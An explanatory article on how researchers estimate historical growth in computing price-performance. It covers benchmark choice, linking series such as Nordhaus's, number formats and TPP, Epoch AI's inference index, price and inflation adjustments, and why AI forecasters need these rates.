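# Estimating historical growth in computing performance from hardware prices and benchmarks

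## What is being estimated, and why forecasters use it

Price-performance is the computing performance that a unit of money buys, for example arithmetic operations per second per dollar of purchase price. It has risen since the 1940s, at very different rates in different decades and for different kinds of machine. To estimate a historical rate, a researcher collects machines from several years, divides the performance of each by its price, and finds the constant yearly growth rate that best fits the results. Forecasters extend that rate into the future to estimate how much computing a given budget will buy.

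Two computers are enough for a rough estimate. *PCs I Have Known*, one owner's record of home-built computers, lists each machine's parts, prices and a few speed tests. In June 1997 the owner spent $3,059 on a PC with a 266 MHz Pentium II processor, and a test program measured its main memory at 105 megabytes per second. A PC with a 1.6 GHz Athlon, built in January 2002, cost $2,239, and its memory ran at 512 megabytes per second. Memory speed rose by a factor of 4.9 in about 4.6 years, or 41% a year. Because the later machine was also cheaper, memory speed per dollar rose by a factor of 6.7, or 51% a year.

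Other tests on the same two machines show different growth rates. Disk speed rose by about 34% a year, and the speed of the second-level cache, a small fast memory close to the processor, rose by about 60%. The prices are also not fully comparable, because the 2002 total includes $500 for a disc recorder, and the 1997 machine had extra memory by the time of the test, at a price the owner did not record. The owner offers the tests only as a rough sense of how PCs evolved.

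A benchmark is a program that people run on different machines to compare their speed. Many benchmarks report a score relative to a reference machine. Coding Horror's *Moore's Law in Practical Terms* describes SysMark 2004, an office-software benchmark on which a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 scores 100 and a computer twice as fast scores 200. For scientific and AI computing, people more often measure speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

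Prices from different years also need to be converted to constant dollars, which restate them in the money of one chosen year using an index of general inflation. Braverman (2024), in *Finally replacing an elderly desktop machine*, listed 13 computers bought since 1991. The oldest cost $2,689, equal to $6,003 in 2024 dollars, and the newest cost $2,009. The price of a desktop had fallen by a quarter in dollars as paid, but by two-thirds in constant dollars. The 51% above is slightly low because it uses dollars as paid.

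### Moore's law, speed, price-performance and total computing

People use "progress in computing" to mean growth in at least four quantities: the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of one machine, the speed that a dollar buys, and the total computing power people buy. These have grown at different rates, so a forecast that substitutes one for another can be badly wrong.

Moore's law is about transistors, the tiny switches that engineers use to build circuits. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from manufacturing costs. Packing more components onto one piece of silicon spread its cost over more of them, but past some point the share of working chips fell so far that the cost per component rose again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed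 that this number was roughly doubling every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. His trend line used five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, the version that people usually quote now.

Moore's article forecast that by 1970, manufacturing a component would cost a tenth of what it did in 1965. But a buyer cares about the cost of calculations, not components. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on how hardware affects AI forecasts, points out that designers can use extra transistors for memory or more processor cores, which may or may not make a given program run faster. For general-purpose processors (CPUs), speed kept up with transistor counts until about 2005 and then fell behind. When the programmer Jeff Atwood replaced a 2011 PC, in Coding Horror's *Building a PC, Part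 VIII*, a single core of a high-end Intel processor had become only 30% to 40% faster in about four years, whereas doubling every two years would have made it four times as fast.

A machine can also be faster because its buyer paid more. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, compares two flagship Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 at $5,700 and the H100 of 2022 at $34,000. The H100 cost six times as much and performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it is roughly a hundred times as fast. Treating the whole hundredfold gain as a fall in the cost of computing would overstate that fall by a factor of six. Larger budgets also account for part of the growth in the speed of the leading AI supercomputers, whose hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year in the data that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) analysed.

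Dividing by price removes that effect. For instance, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* measures calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU. GPUs are chips that perform many calculations at once, and they do most of the computation in training AI systems. The measure includes only the purchase price, not the cost of electricity, cooling or buildings.

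Price-performance has grown both slower and faster than Moore's law, whose two-year doubling amounts to 41% a year. Bergal's *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* found growth of about 16% a year for consumer processors between 2006 and 2020, measured on the Geekbench benchmark. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. The two figures cover different products and measures of performance, so the gap between them does not mean that one trend sped up.

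The performance of AI chips can grow faster than their transistor count because designers have other ways to speed them up. They can design the chip for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs and have it use shorter, less precise numbers; halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations per second. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises a breakdown by Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report models when transformative AI might become affordable, in which price-performance could rise about 144-fold in some 20 years. Better transistors, the traditional focus of Moore's law, contribute a factor of 3. Chip designs specific to AI contribute a factor of 6, and cheaper production and pricing contribute a factor of 8, as designs stabilise and makers spread their development costs over longer production runs.

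Total computing power bought grows faster still, because spending also grows. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The quarterly records behind the 49% estimate can be used to separate growth in spending from growth in performance per dollar for one year. Buyers spent roughly $120 billion on the chips in those records in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, or 1.6 times as much, with both figures in 2025 dollars. The average dollar bought 1.9 times as much performance in 2025 as in 2024. Both factors grew quickly that year, and together they gave buyers about 3.1 times as much computing power.

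### Converting between growth rates

Papers report growth in several forms, so comparing their results means converting between them. All the forms assume constant percentage growth. If price-performance starts at P and grows by a fraction g each year, after t years it is P × (1 + g)^t. This growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor.

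To find the doubling time, set (1 + g)^t equal to 2 and take logarithms of both sides. Setting it equal to 10 gives the tenfold time in the same way:

- doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)
- tenfold time in years = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)
- orders of magnitude per year = log10(1 + g)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the last line is the inverse of the tenfold time. If growth is 41% a year (more exactly, 41.4%), the natural logarithm of the growth factor, 1.414, is 0.3466. Dividing ln 2 (0.693) by 0.3466 gives a doubling time of 2 years, and dividing ln 10 (2.303) by 0.3466 gives a tenfold time of 6.6 years. The rate is therefore 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

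Performance that doubles every two years grows less than 50% a year, because the second year's growth compounds on the first. Multiples can also mislead, since "2.5 times a year" means growth of 150% and "1.49 times a year" means growth of 49%.

The rates below all come from work on price-performance, except the two-year doubling, which stands in for Moore's law. The fastest is from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) estimates that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years.

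| Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain in 10 years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4.7 years | 15.5 years | 0.06 | 4.4× | Consumer processors, 2006–2020 (Bergal) |
| 32% | 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 0.12 | 16× | Cotra's 2020 forecast |
| 41% | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 0.15 | 32× | A doubling every two years |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years | 0.17 | 54× | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) |
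| 78% | 1.2 years | 4.0 years | 0.25 | 316× | Computers, about 1990–2015 (AI Impacts) |

Computer performance does not grow by the same percentage every year. *PCs I Have Known* lists memory speeds of 103 megabytes per second in 1995, 105 in 1997, 199 in 1999 and 512 in 2002. Someone with only the first two figures would have concluded that memory was barely getting faster. A constant growth rate summarizes such a series, but it may not hold in future years.

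### Why AI forecasters want the number

The computing power available to train or run an AI system is the money spent on hardware multiplied by price-performance, which here means speed per dollar. To get the total number of operations a dollar buys, a forecaster also multiplies by the number of seconds the hardware runs and by the share of its peak speed it achieves, which Cotra put at about a third. Epoch AI's average for chips sold at the end of 2025 works out to about 175 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar at peak. If the chips run for three years (an assumed figure) at a third of that speed, each dollar buys about 5.5 × 10^18 operations, and a billion dollars buys about 5.5 × 10^27. Cotra's model also multiplies by algorithmic progress, since better methods get more out of the same number of operations.

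Recent growth in the computing used to train frontier language models has come mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that this computing has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for everything that makes computing cheaper, which is close to the measured growth in chip price-performance.

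Spending cannot keep growing at that pace for long. Cotra assumed that it might eventually reach 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is quadrupling each year. From an annual rate of $40 billion, it would pass $300 billion, or roughly 1% of US GDP, in about a year and a half. The comparison is loose because Cotra's ceiling applied to a single training run, while Anthropic's spending covers all its computing. Once budgets grow only as fast as the economy, further growth in computing power has to come almost entirely from price-performance, and the table's differences of a few percentage points start to determine the forecast.

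Predictions about AI often assume that hardware will keep getting cheaper at the usual pace, so Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, checked that pace and found that it appeared to have slowed. Computing had been taking about four years to become ten times cheaper and was now taking more like twelve. Over twelve years, the old pace gives a thousandfold gain and the slower one a tenfold gain. The 2017 finding is now out of date, and the 49% a year for AI chips since 2023 is well above the slower pace, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on an assumption that forecasters seldom examine.

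Grace also found that the records were poor, with conflicting prices and speeds for the same hardware. Large errors in single data points barely affect the trend over a period in which computing becomes ten or fifteen orders of magnitude cheaper, but they can hide it completely over a few years.

Most of the data comes from records of personal computers, supercomputers and chips. Owners of personal computers report what they paid and how fast their machines run, either on their own pages or through collections such as PassMark, a company that publishes benchmark scores for processors. For supercomputers bought by government laboratories, the contract price and benchmark speed are often public. For chips, catalogues such as Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* take performance from manufacturers' datasheets and release prices from news coverage and price archives. Sales records such as Epoch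 AI's *AI chips* use financial reports and company disclosures to estimate how many of each chip were sold.

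## Choosing a performance measure that works across decades

Records of computer performance use different units for different periods and types of machine. Computers from the 1960s to the 1980s usually have ratings in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and recent home computers have PassMark or Geekbench scores. Supercomputers have results on the LINPACK benchmark, and AI chips have a peak speed in FLOP/s. No single measure covers all of these machines, so building a long series requires converting between measures. A bad conversion can affect the estimated growth rate more than the actual improvement in hardware does.

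### What the main measures test

MIPS counts the instructions that a processor carries out each second. An instruction is one basic order, such as adding two numbers or moving a number to another place in memory. The economist Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives the formula

MIPS = clock rate / (cycles per instruction × 10^6)

where the clock rate is the number of cycles per second of the processor's internal clock. A processor that runs at 10 million cycles a second and needs two cycles per instruction has a rating of 5 MIPS.

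In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) considered MIPS (millions of instructions per second) misleading. Division takes much more work than addition, and operations on long numbers do more than operations on short ones, but each counts as one instruction. Some processors have 200 to 400 different instructions and others only 30 to 50 simpler ones, so the same job can take more instructions on one machine than on another. He compared MIPS to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute instead of its speed or fuel economy. Some studies of large computers reduced the problem by weighting each type of instruction by how often computer centres used it. Nordhaus thought these weighted ratings were probably the only benchmarks to come close to an ideal measure.

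Dhrystone, a short program from 1984, tests integer operations. Many later "MIPS" ratings are Dhrystone scores divided by the score of the VAX 11-780, a Digital Equipment Corporation computer rated at 1 MIPS by convention. A rating of 50 means that a machine runs Dhrystone 50 times as fast as the VAX, regardless of how many instructions it executes per second. Dhrystone does not test floating-point arithmetic, and it is small enough to fit in the cache of later processors, so their scores depend little on the speed of main memory.

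Whetstone, a British benchmark from the 1970s, does the same job for floating-point work, mixing basic arithmetic with functions such as sines and logarithms. It is also too small to test memory. LINPACK solves a dense set of linear equations, in which nearly every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n^3 operations, so dividing that by the running time gives a measured speed in FLOP/s. Supercomputers are well suited to such regular arithmetic, so LINPACK results overstate how fast they run programs that fetch scattered data from memory.

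PassMark and Geekbench run a mix of consumer tasks, such as compressing files, encrypting data and processing images, and combine the results into one score. The mix is closer to what PC owners do, but the companies that make the benchmarks choose the tasks and their weights. The scores have no natural unit, and very few exist for computers made before the 2000s.

Peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic units on a chip multiplied by the operations each can do per cycle and by the clock rate, so calculating it requires no test. Manufacturers publish it for almost every AI chip, even those that outsiders cannot buy. But it does not account for the time that the arithmetic units spend waiting for data.

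### Nordhaus's scale from hand calculation to modern computers

The longest series of computer performance is Nordhaus's. His 2007 version covers 253 devices, from hand calculation in the 19th century to personal computers in 2006. The unit, which other writers often call a standard operation, is a "unit of computer power" in the 2002 paper and a "computation per second" in the 2007 one. In the later paper, the speed of a person calculating by hand equals 1. Nordhaus placed other devices on this scale in five steps:

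1. He set the speed of hand calculation. Someone who needs 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them has a speed of about 1. The data came from a 1909 publication by Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, from estimates by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and from Nordhaus's own tests.
2. He compared devices from before about 1944 mainly by the time they took to add numbers of the same length. Many could not multiply, so he assumed that their operators multiplied by repeated addition.
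3. He used a formula by Moravec to convert these times into a measure that also works for computers.
4. For computers from about the Second World War until the 1970s, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, a US research organisation. It also includes the time that a machine takes to read data in and print results.
5. For later computers he used benchmarks, first Dhrystone and then the tests of the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). The VAX 11-780 connects them to the older measures, with a speed of about 150 million.

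Moravec's formula, as the 2007 paper gives it, is

computer power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates the bits of information each operation delivers. The denominator is the average time per operation if a machine does seven additions for every multiplication. By hand, an addition takes 7 seconds and a multiplication takes 80, so the average is (7 × 7 + 80) / 8, or 16.1 seconds. A five-digit number is about 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus assumes a person has a working memory of 3.3 bits, or one decimal digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16.0, which gives a speed of 1.0, as expected.

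Linking one benchmark to the next requires machines with results on both. A computer with 40 times the VAX's Dhrystone score has a speed of 40 × 150 million, or 6 billion. If the same computer also has a SPEC score, dividing 6 billion by that score gives a factor for converting newer computers' SPEC scores to speeds. This works only if scores on the two benchmarks are proportional across machines. Nordhaus judged that modern benchmarks were "essentially scalar multiples of one another".

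The links are weakest before 1945. Nordhaus and a colleague found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three. One reason is that measured speed depends on the operator's skill, as with the abacus. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120. The champion's speed implies that an abacus is about 4.5 times as fast as hand calculation, but the requirements for the lowest Japanese abacus licence in the 1950s imply an advantage of only about 10%.

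Specialised machines are also hard to place on a general scale. In a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulator processed 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours, faster than any other method of counting people by category. It could not subtract, multiply or divide, so its rating depends almost entirely on how much weight the performance measure gives to counting.

Knight's formula adds another uncertainty because two papers give different versions of it. The formula multiplies memory by a term for word length and divides the product by the time for calculation, input and output. The 2002 paper takes the square root of this ratio, while the 2007 paper prints the formula without the root. Quadrupling a machine's memory at the same speed therefore doubles its score with the root and quadruples it without.

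The tasks used to measure performance also change over time. Early ratings are based on addition, while the SPEC tests from 2000 use 26 programs for tasks such as playing chess, compressing data and simulating crashes. An ideal index would weight each task by its economic value, but Nordhaus found almost no data on what people used computers for in each period. He also left out the contribution of software and networks.

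These errors matter little over the whole period, during which speed rose about two trillionfold. An error of a factor of three spread over 156 years changes the annual growth rate by 0.7 percentage points, but between two machines built ten years apart it would change the rate by about 12 points. Nordhaus's series is therefore suited to comparing long eras of computing but unreliable for estimating growth over a few years if the performance measure changes during that time.

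### Converting MIPS to FLOP/s

A forecaster interested in AI or scientific computing wants growth in FLOP/s, but much of the older data is in MIPS. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what simulating a human brain on a computer would require, compared the two measures and found that FLOP/s grew as roughly the 0.89 power of MIPS:

FLOP/s ∝ MIPS^0.89

If MIPS doubles, FLOP/s rises by a factor of 2^0.89, or 1.85. When MIPS doubles every two years, FLOP/s doubles every 2.25 years, so MIPS grows 41% a year and FLOP/s grows 36%. This difference compounds, and after 20 years MIPS has risen 1,024-fold and FLOP/s about 480-fold.

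The exponent applies only to speed, so a researcher should convert speeds before dividing by price. Suppose a new computer has twice the MIPS of an old one at half the price. Its MIPS per dollar is 4 times as high, and its FLOP/s per dollar is 1.85 × 2, or 3.7, times as high. Applying the exponent to the fourfold gain would give 3.4, which is too low because the exponent would also shrink the effect of the price cut.

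The relationship describes machines built before 2008, most of them general-purpose computers. It is unreliable for AI chips because their designers have added arithmetic units much faster than they have increased the number of instructions the chips handle.

### How a series breaks

A series that keeps the same benchmark name can still contain jumps unrelated to hardware, because benchmark makers often reset the scale when they release new versions. Geekbench 4 assigned 4,000 points to an Intel laptop processor, while Geekbench 5 assigned 1,000 points to an Intel desktop processor. When Bergal collected Geekbench scores for AI Impacts, results from different versions differed about fivefold. Joining old scores to new ones without correcting for a fivefold drop would make ten years of growth at 16% a year look like a slight decline.

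To compare scores from two versions of a benchmark, researchers usually find processors tested on both, calculate the ratio of each processor's two scores, and use the typical ratio to convert the other scores. Because the versions contain different tasks, the ratio varies from one processor to another, so the converted scores still contain some error.

Another jump occurs when a series switches from the speed of one processor core to the combined speed of all cores. The two grew at similar rates while most processors had a single core, but later diverged. The computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson reported in a 2018 lecture, cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, that the speed of a single thread (one sequence of instructions) grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018. If single-core speed rises 3% a year and the number of cores doubles in four years, the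 combined speed can rise by up to 22% a year. The right figure depends on how well the software can divide its work among cores, and a program that cannot divide its work speeds up by only 3% a year.

Geekbench publishes separate scores for one core and all cores, but the all-core score changed meaning in version 6. Through version 5, each core worked on its own copy of a task. In version 6, the cores work together on a single task, as they do in most real programs, so extra cores raise the score less.

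Mixing peak speed with measured speed also creates a false trend. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares a theoretical model of AI chips with 111 test runs of the language model Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. If chips reach 65% of peak, a researcher who used measured speeds for old chips and peak speeds for new ones would overstate the gain by a factor of 1.5. Over five years, that error adds 9% a year to the apparent growth rate.

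Measured speeds, however, depend on how people use the machine. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 on a test by the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, but each user received only about 32. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, and each user received 161. A series that used the total for 1,536 requests one year and the total for five the next would show a 61-fold change in the speed of the same hardware.

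### Number formats and Total Processing Performance

A change of number format can double a chip's rated FLOP/s. Supercomputers traditionally use 64 bits for each number, while AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16, 8 and now sometimes 4. The choice of format can greatly affect a comparison. IFP, a US think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling to China, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026, depending on whether one counts the 4-bit or 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

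Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that the US government uses in its export controls on chips, corrects for format by multiplying speed by the number of bits:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 chip, from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second and has no 8-bit floating-point mode. The H100, from 2022, performs 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Comparing the fastest of these modes on each chip gives a gain of 6.3 times, but a factor of two comes from using shorter numbers. TPP adjusts for this by multiplying speed by bit length, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992 for the A100 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 for the H100. That is a gain of 3.2 times, the same as at 16 bits.

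The correction is exact only when halving the number of bits doubles the speed, which is not always true of newer chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 GB300 chips performs 1,080 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, or 15,000 trillion per chip, which gives a TPP of 60,000. At 8 bits, the chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which gives a TPP of about 40,000. The export rules use the highest value, but a historical series needs to make the same choice for every chip.

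TPP also works poorly for joining supercomputer records to AI chip records. The H100 performs only 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. If a series switched from 64-bit to 8-bit operations at the H100, TPP would rise nearly fourfold even though the chip was the same.

Whether a shorter number format is real progress depends on the user. An AI developer whose model works equally well at 8 bits gets the full 6.3-fold gain when moving from an A100 to an H100, and TPP understates that gain. For a physicist whose simulation needs 64 bits, the 8-bit speed is irrelevant. TPP is most useful for tracking the hardware itself when the formats people use are changing.

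### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Every version of peak FLOP/s leaves out memory, which often limits how fast chips can run a trained AI model (inference). A language model first processes the user's input, then writes its answer one token at a time. Chips can process the input tokens in parallel, so arithmetic speed usually determines how long the first stage takes. To write each new token, chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory again, along with stored results for the conversation so far. The length of this second stage therefore usually depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second.

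Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch works through an example with 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model whose weights take up 500 gigabytes. At a bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, fetching the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. For a batch of B users, before any losses to inefficiency, the two kinds of work take

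- arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The chips can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines when the batch finishes. With 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving data takes 919, so doubling the chips' FLOP/s would not produce any more tokens. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above 869 users. Successive chips can improve very unevenly in FLOP/s and memory bandwidth. For example, the GB300 has 50% more 4-bit FLOP/s than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth.

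*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li models how much of a fixed workload each chip could serve and expresses the result in GB300 equivalents. The workloads represent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and must keep long histories in memory. According to Nexithon Technologies, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on these workloads, so an H100 counts as 0.04 GB300 equivalents. In 8-bit FLOP/s, the GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

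Memory capacity helps explain how the gap can be so large. In Epoch AI's example, the stored results for 8,000 tokens take up 280 megabytes, so a 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. After loading the 500-gigabyte model, it has room for about 31 such conversations, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and also needs only one copy of the model, so it has room for about 4,500 conversations, or 63 per chip. That is 16 times as many per chip. This is a simplified calculation for one model, and the Index also includes the speed of memory and of the connections.

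The connections between chips alone make a large difference. The GB300 and the B300 use the same type of silicon, but Nvidia links GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight. The Index gives the GB300 about 1.9 times the B300's capacity per chip. When 72 chips share a model, each holds and fetches a smaller part of the weights, which leaves more memory and bandwidth for users' conversations. This works only with fast connections, because the chips also have to exchange more data.

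Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the Index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average unit of 8-bit computing capacity could therefore do 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

The most likely reason is a change in the mix of chips. If GB300s have 25 times the inference capacity of H100s and 2.5 times the 8-bit speed, they provide ten times as much inference per unit of 8-bit speed. If these were the only two chips in the world, raising the GB300's share of total 8-bit computing power from 20% to 44% would produce the 1.8-fold gain. The actual mix includes many other chips, but the example shows that a moderate shift towards newer systems can account for the difference.

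Epoch AI's earlier projection was lower. In May 2026 it estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing capacity 3.4-fold, and it expected inference capacity for a fixed model to grow at about the slower rate. That projection assumed that all the chips were GB200s and GB300s in racks of 72, so it left out the gain from moving away from older chips in groups of eight. That gain is probably a large part of the 4.6-fold growth, and it will end once most of the computing power is in the newer systems.

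The Index covers only recent AI chips, so it cannot extend a series back to the era of MIPS. Its results also depend on the workload. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), the amount of arithmetic that AI agents need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity varies substantially between uses such as chatting and operating a computer. A different mix of agents could change the 25-fold advantage considerably.

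### Matching the measure to the question

A good rule is to choose the measure whose test most resembles the work in question and to keep its version, format and conditions the same throughout the period. If no single measure covers the whole period, estimating growth separately for each part is safer than linking scores from different measures through a single machine.

| Question | Suitable measure | What to keep the same |
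|---|---|---|
| How did computing change over a century? | Nordhaus's computations per second | The method of linking benchmarks |
| How much faster did home computers become? | PassMark or Geekbench | Benchmark version, and one core or all cores |
| How much scientific simulation can a laboratory run? | LINPACK speed | 64-bit numbers |
| How much computing is available to train AI? | FLOP/s, adjusted for the share of peak speed that chips reach | Number format |
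| How many AI agents can the world's chips run? | Inference Performance Index | Workload |

For a buyer choosing between current AI chips, a direct test is better than any of these. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a benchmark that runs many AI agents at once on real hardware and reports the tokens processed per chip, per megawatt of power and per dollar of hourly rental. The chips' ranking can change depending on which of the three measures is used. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), which compares chips from several manufacturers on similar work, notes that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

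## Choosing and adjusting the price

The same computer has an advertised price, a lower price for buyers who get a discount, and a rental price charged by companies that rent it out. An error in the price affects the estimated growth rate only if the percentage error changes over time, because a constant percentage error cancels when a researcher divides one year's figure by another's.

### Launch price, price paid or second-hand price

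Most hardware catalogues list the launch price, which is easy to find and has a definite date, but many buyers pay less. If everyone always gets 20% off, list prices still give the right growth rate. But if discounts rise from zero to 30% over five years, list prices understate growth by about 7% a year.

Discounts often depend on a model's age. Makers may sell old models at a discount while reporting the list price to statisticians, as Gordon (1990) noted in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, a study of computer prices from 1951 to 1984. Pairing each launch price with the launch year avoids much of this problem. Receipts are better for working out what one person paid, although their totals reflect sale discounts, taxes and bundled software.

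Mixing new and second-hand prices can distort a growth estimate. If a four-year-old computer that cost $1,000 new now sells for $250, its speed per dollar has quadrupled although its hardware hasn't changed. Buyers compare used computers with new ones, so used prices roughly follow the price-performance of new machines, but buyers also pay less because of wear and the missing warranty. In a ten-year series that starts with new prices and ends with second-hand ones, a fourfold difference like this could add 15% a year to the measured growth.

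### Chip, card or whole computer

In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell PC that contained it cost $809, according to Nordhaus. If Intel had doubled the chip's speed at the same price, speed per dollar would have doubled for both the chip and the PC. If Intel had instead halved the price at the same speed, speed per dollar would have doubled for the chip but risen only 16% for the PC, which would still have cost $700.

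The price of a graphics card covers memory and a circuit board as well as the processor. A supercomputer contract may cover the whole installation, and some AI chips have no open market price. A series that mixes these prices can show a jump when only the amount of equipment included in the price has changed.

### Purchase, rental or full running cost

To turn a purchase price into an hourly cost, Nordhaus charged 10% of the price each year for interest and 10% for loss of value, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year:

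cost per hour = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) / hours used per year

The $809 PC then costs $162 a year, or 8 cents an hour. Running it around the clock would cut this to 1.8 cents. As long as the rates and hours stay the same, the hourly cost falls in proportion to the purchase price. Switching from office hours to round-the-clock use partway through a series would lower the apparent cost of computing by a factor of 4.4 with no change in the hardware.

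Electricity and staff costs usually fall more slowly than hardware costs, so including them in the price lowers the estimated growth rate. Suppose a certain amount of computing costs $100 in hardware and $20 in electricity. If the hardware cost halves and the electricity cost falls by a fifth, the total drops from $120 to $66. A dollar then buys about 1.8 times as much computing, compared with twice as much when only hardware is counted.

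Rental prices include all these costs plus the owner's profit. They are the right prices for someone who rents, but they also change with demand for existing machines, so they can be a poor measure of technical progress over a few years.

### Adjusting for inflation

Converting a growth rate to constant dollars takes one multiplication:

1 + growth in constant dollars = (1 + growth in dollars as paid) × (1 + inflation)

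US consumer prices rose by 22% in five years, or 4.1% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. At that inflation rate, price-performance growth of 30% a year in dollars as paid becomes 35% in constant dollars. With 2% inflation, constant-dollar growth would be 33%.

The best index depends on what the researcher wants to compare with computing. The price index for GDP, which covers everything an economy produces, suits a forecaster who expects computing budgets to grow with the economy. The consumer price index suits comparisons with household spending. Nordhaus also used wages to measure how much computing an hour of work can buy. From 1850 to 2006, computing per constant dollar rose about 7 trillionfold, while computing per hour of wages rose 73 trillionfold. This tenfold difference amounts to only about 1.5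 percentage points of annual growth over the 156 years.

A computer price index is the wrong choice for correcting hardware prices for inflation. Statisticians have already adjusted it for better hardware, so using it would remove most of the progress the researcher wants to measure.

### Advertised prices in BYTE

Even with the right inflation adjustment, the price of a typical computer shows little of the progress in computing. Shape of Code's *Advertised prices of desktop computers during the 1990s* (2026), a post on a data-analysis blog, covers 500 systems advertised in BYTE, then the leading monthly computer magazine in the US. The sample consists of Dell and Gateway advertisements from the June and December issues of 1988 to 1998, plus some from other makers. An AI model extracted the details from scanned pages.

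Advertised computer prices fluctuated through the 1990s without a consistent fall, though inflation alone reduced them by about 30% in real terms over the decade. Memory and disk capacity grew exponentially, so makers were offering better computers for the same money. In Britain, when the cheapest systems reached £1,000, shops began including a printer instead of cutting the price further.

The average advertised price also depends on which systems a company chose to advertise. Dell first advertised systems whose prices differed by a factor of four and later settled on a narrower range. Such a change can move the average even if no computer's price changes. Companies also usually advertised a minimal system and charged extra for more memory or a larger disk, so the advertised price could be lower than what buyers spent.

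Researchers can measure progress by tracking how much performance a fixed amount of money buys (price-performance) or how much a computer of fixed quality costs (a quality-adjusted price index).

### Matched models and hedonic regression

The simplest quality-adjusted index follows matched models, meaning products on sale in both periods being compared. Suppose the price of one PC falls from $1,000 to $900 and that of another from $2,000 to $1,700. The ratios of new price to old are 0.90 and 0.85, and their geometric mean is 0.875, so the index falls by 12.5%. Neither PC has changed, so the fall is purely a change in price.

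A new model has no earlier price, so this method leaves it out when it first appears. Leaving it out is harmless only if new models improve value for money as much as price cuts on old ones do. Gordon considered this assumption clearly invalid for computers. New technology makes speed and memory cheaper, but sellers may not cut the prices of old models to match, and those models may stop selling.

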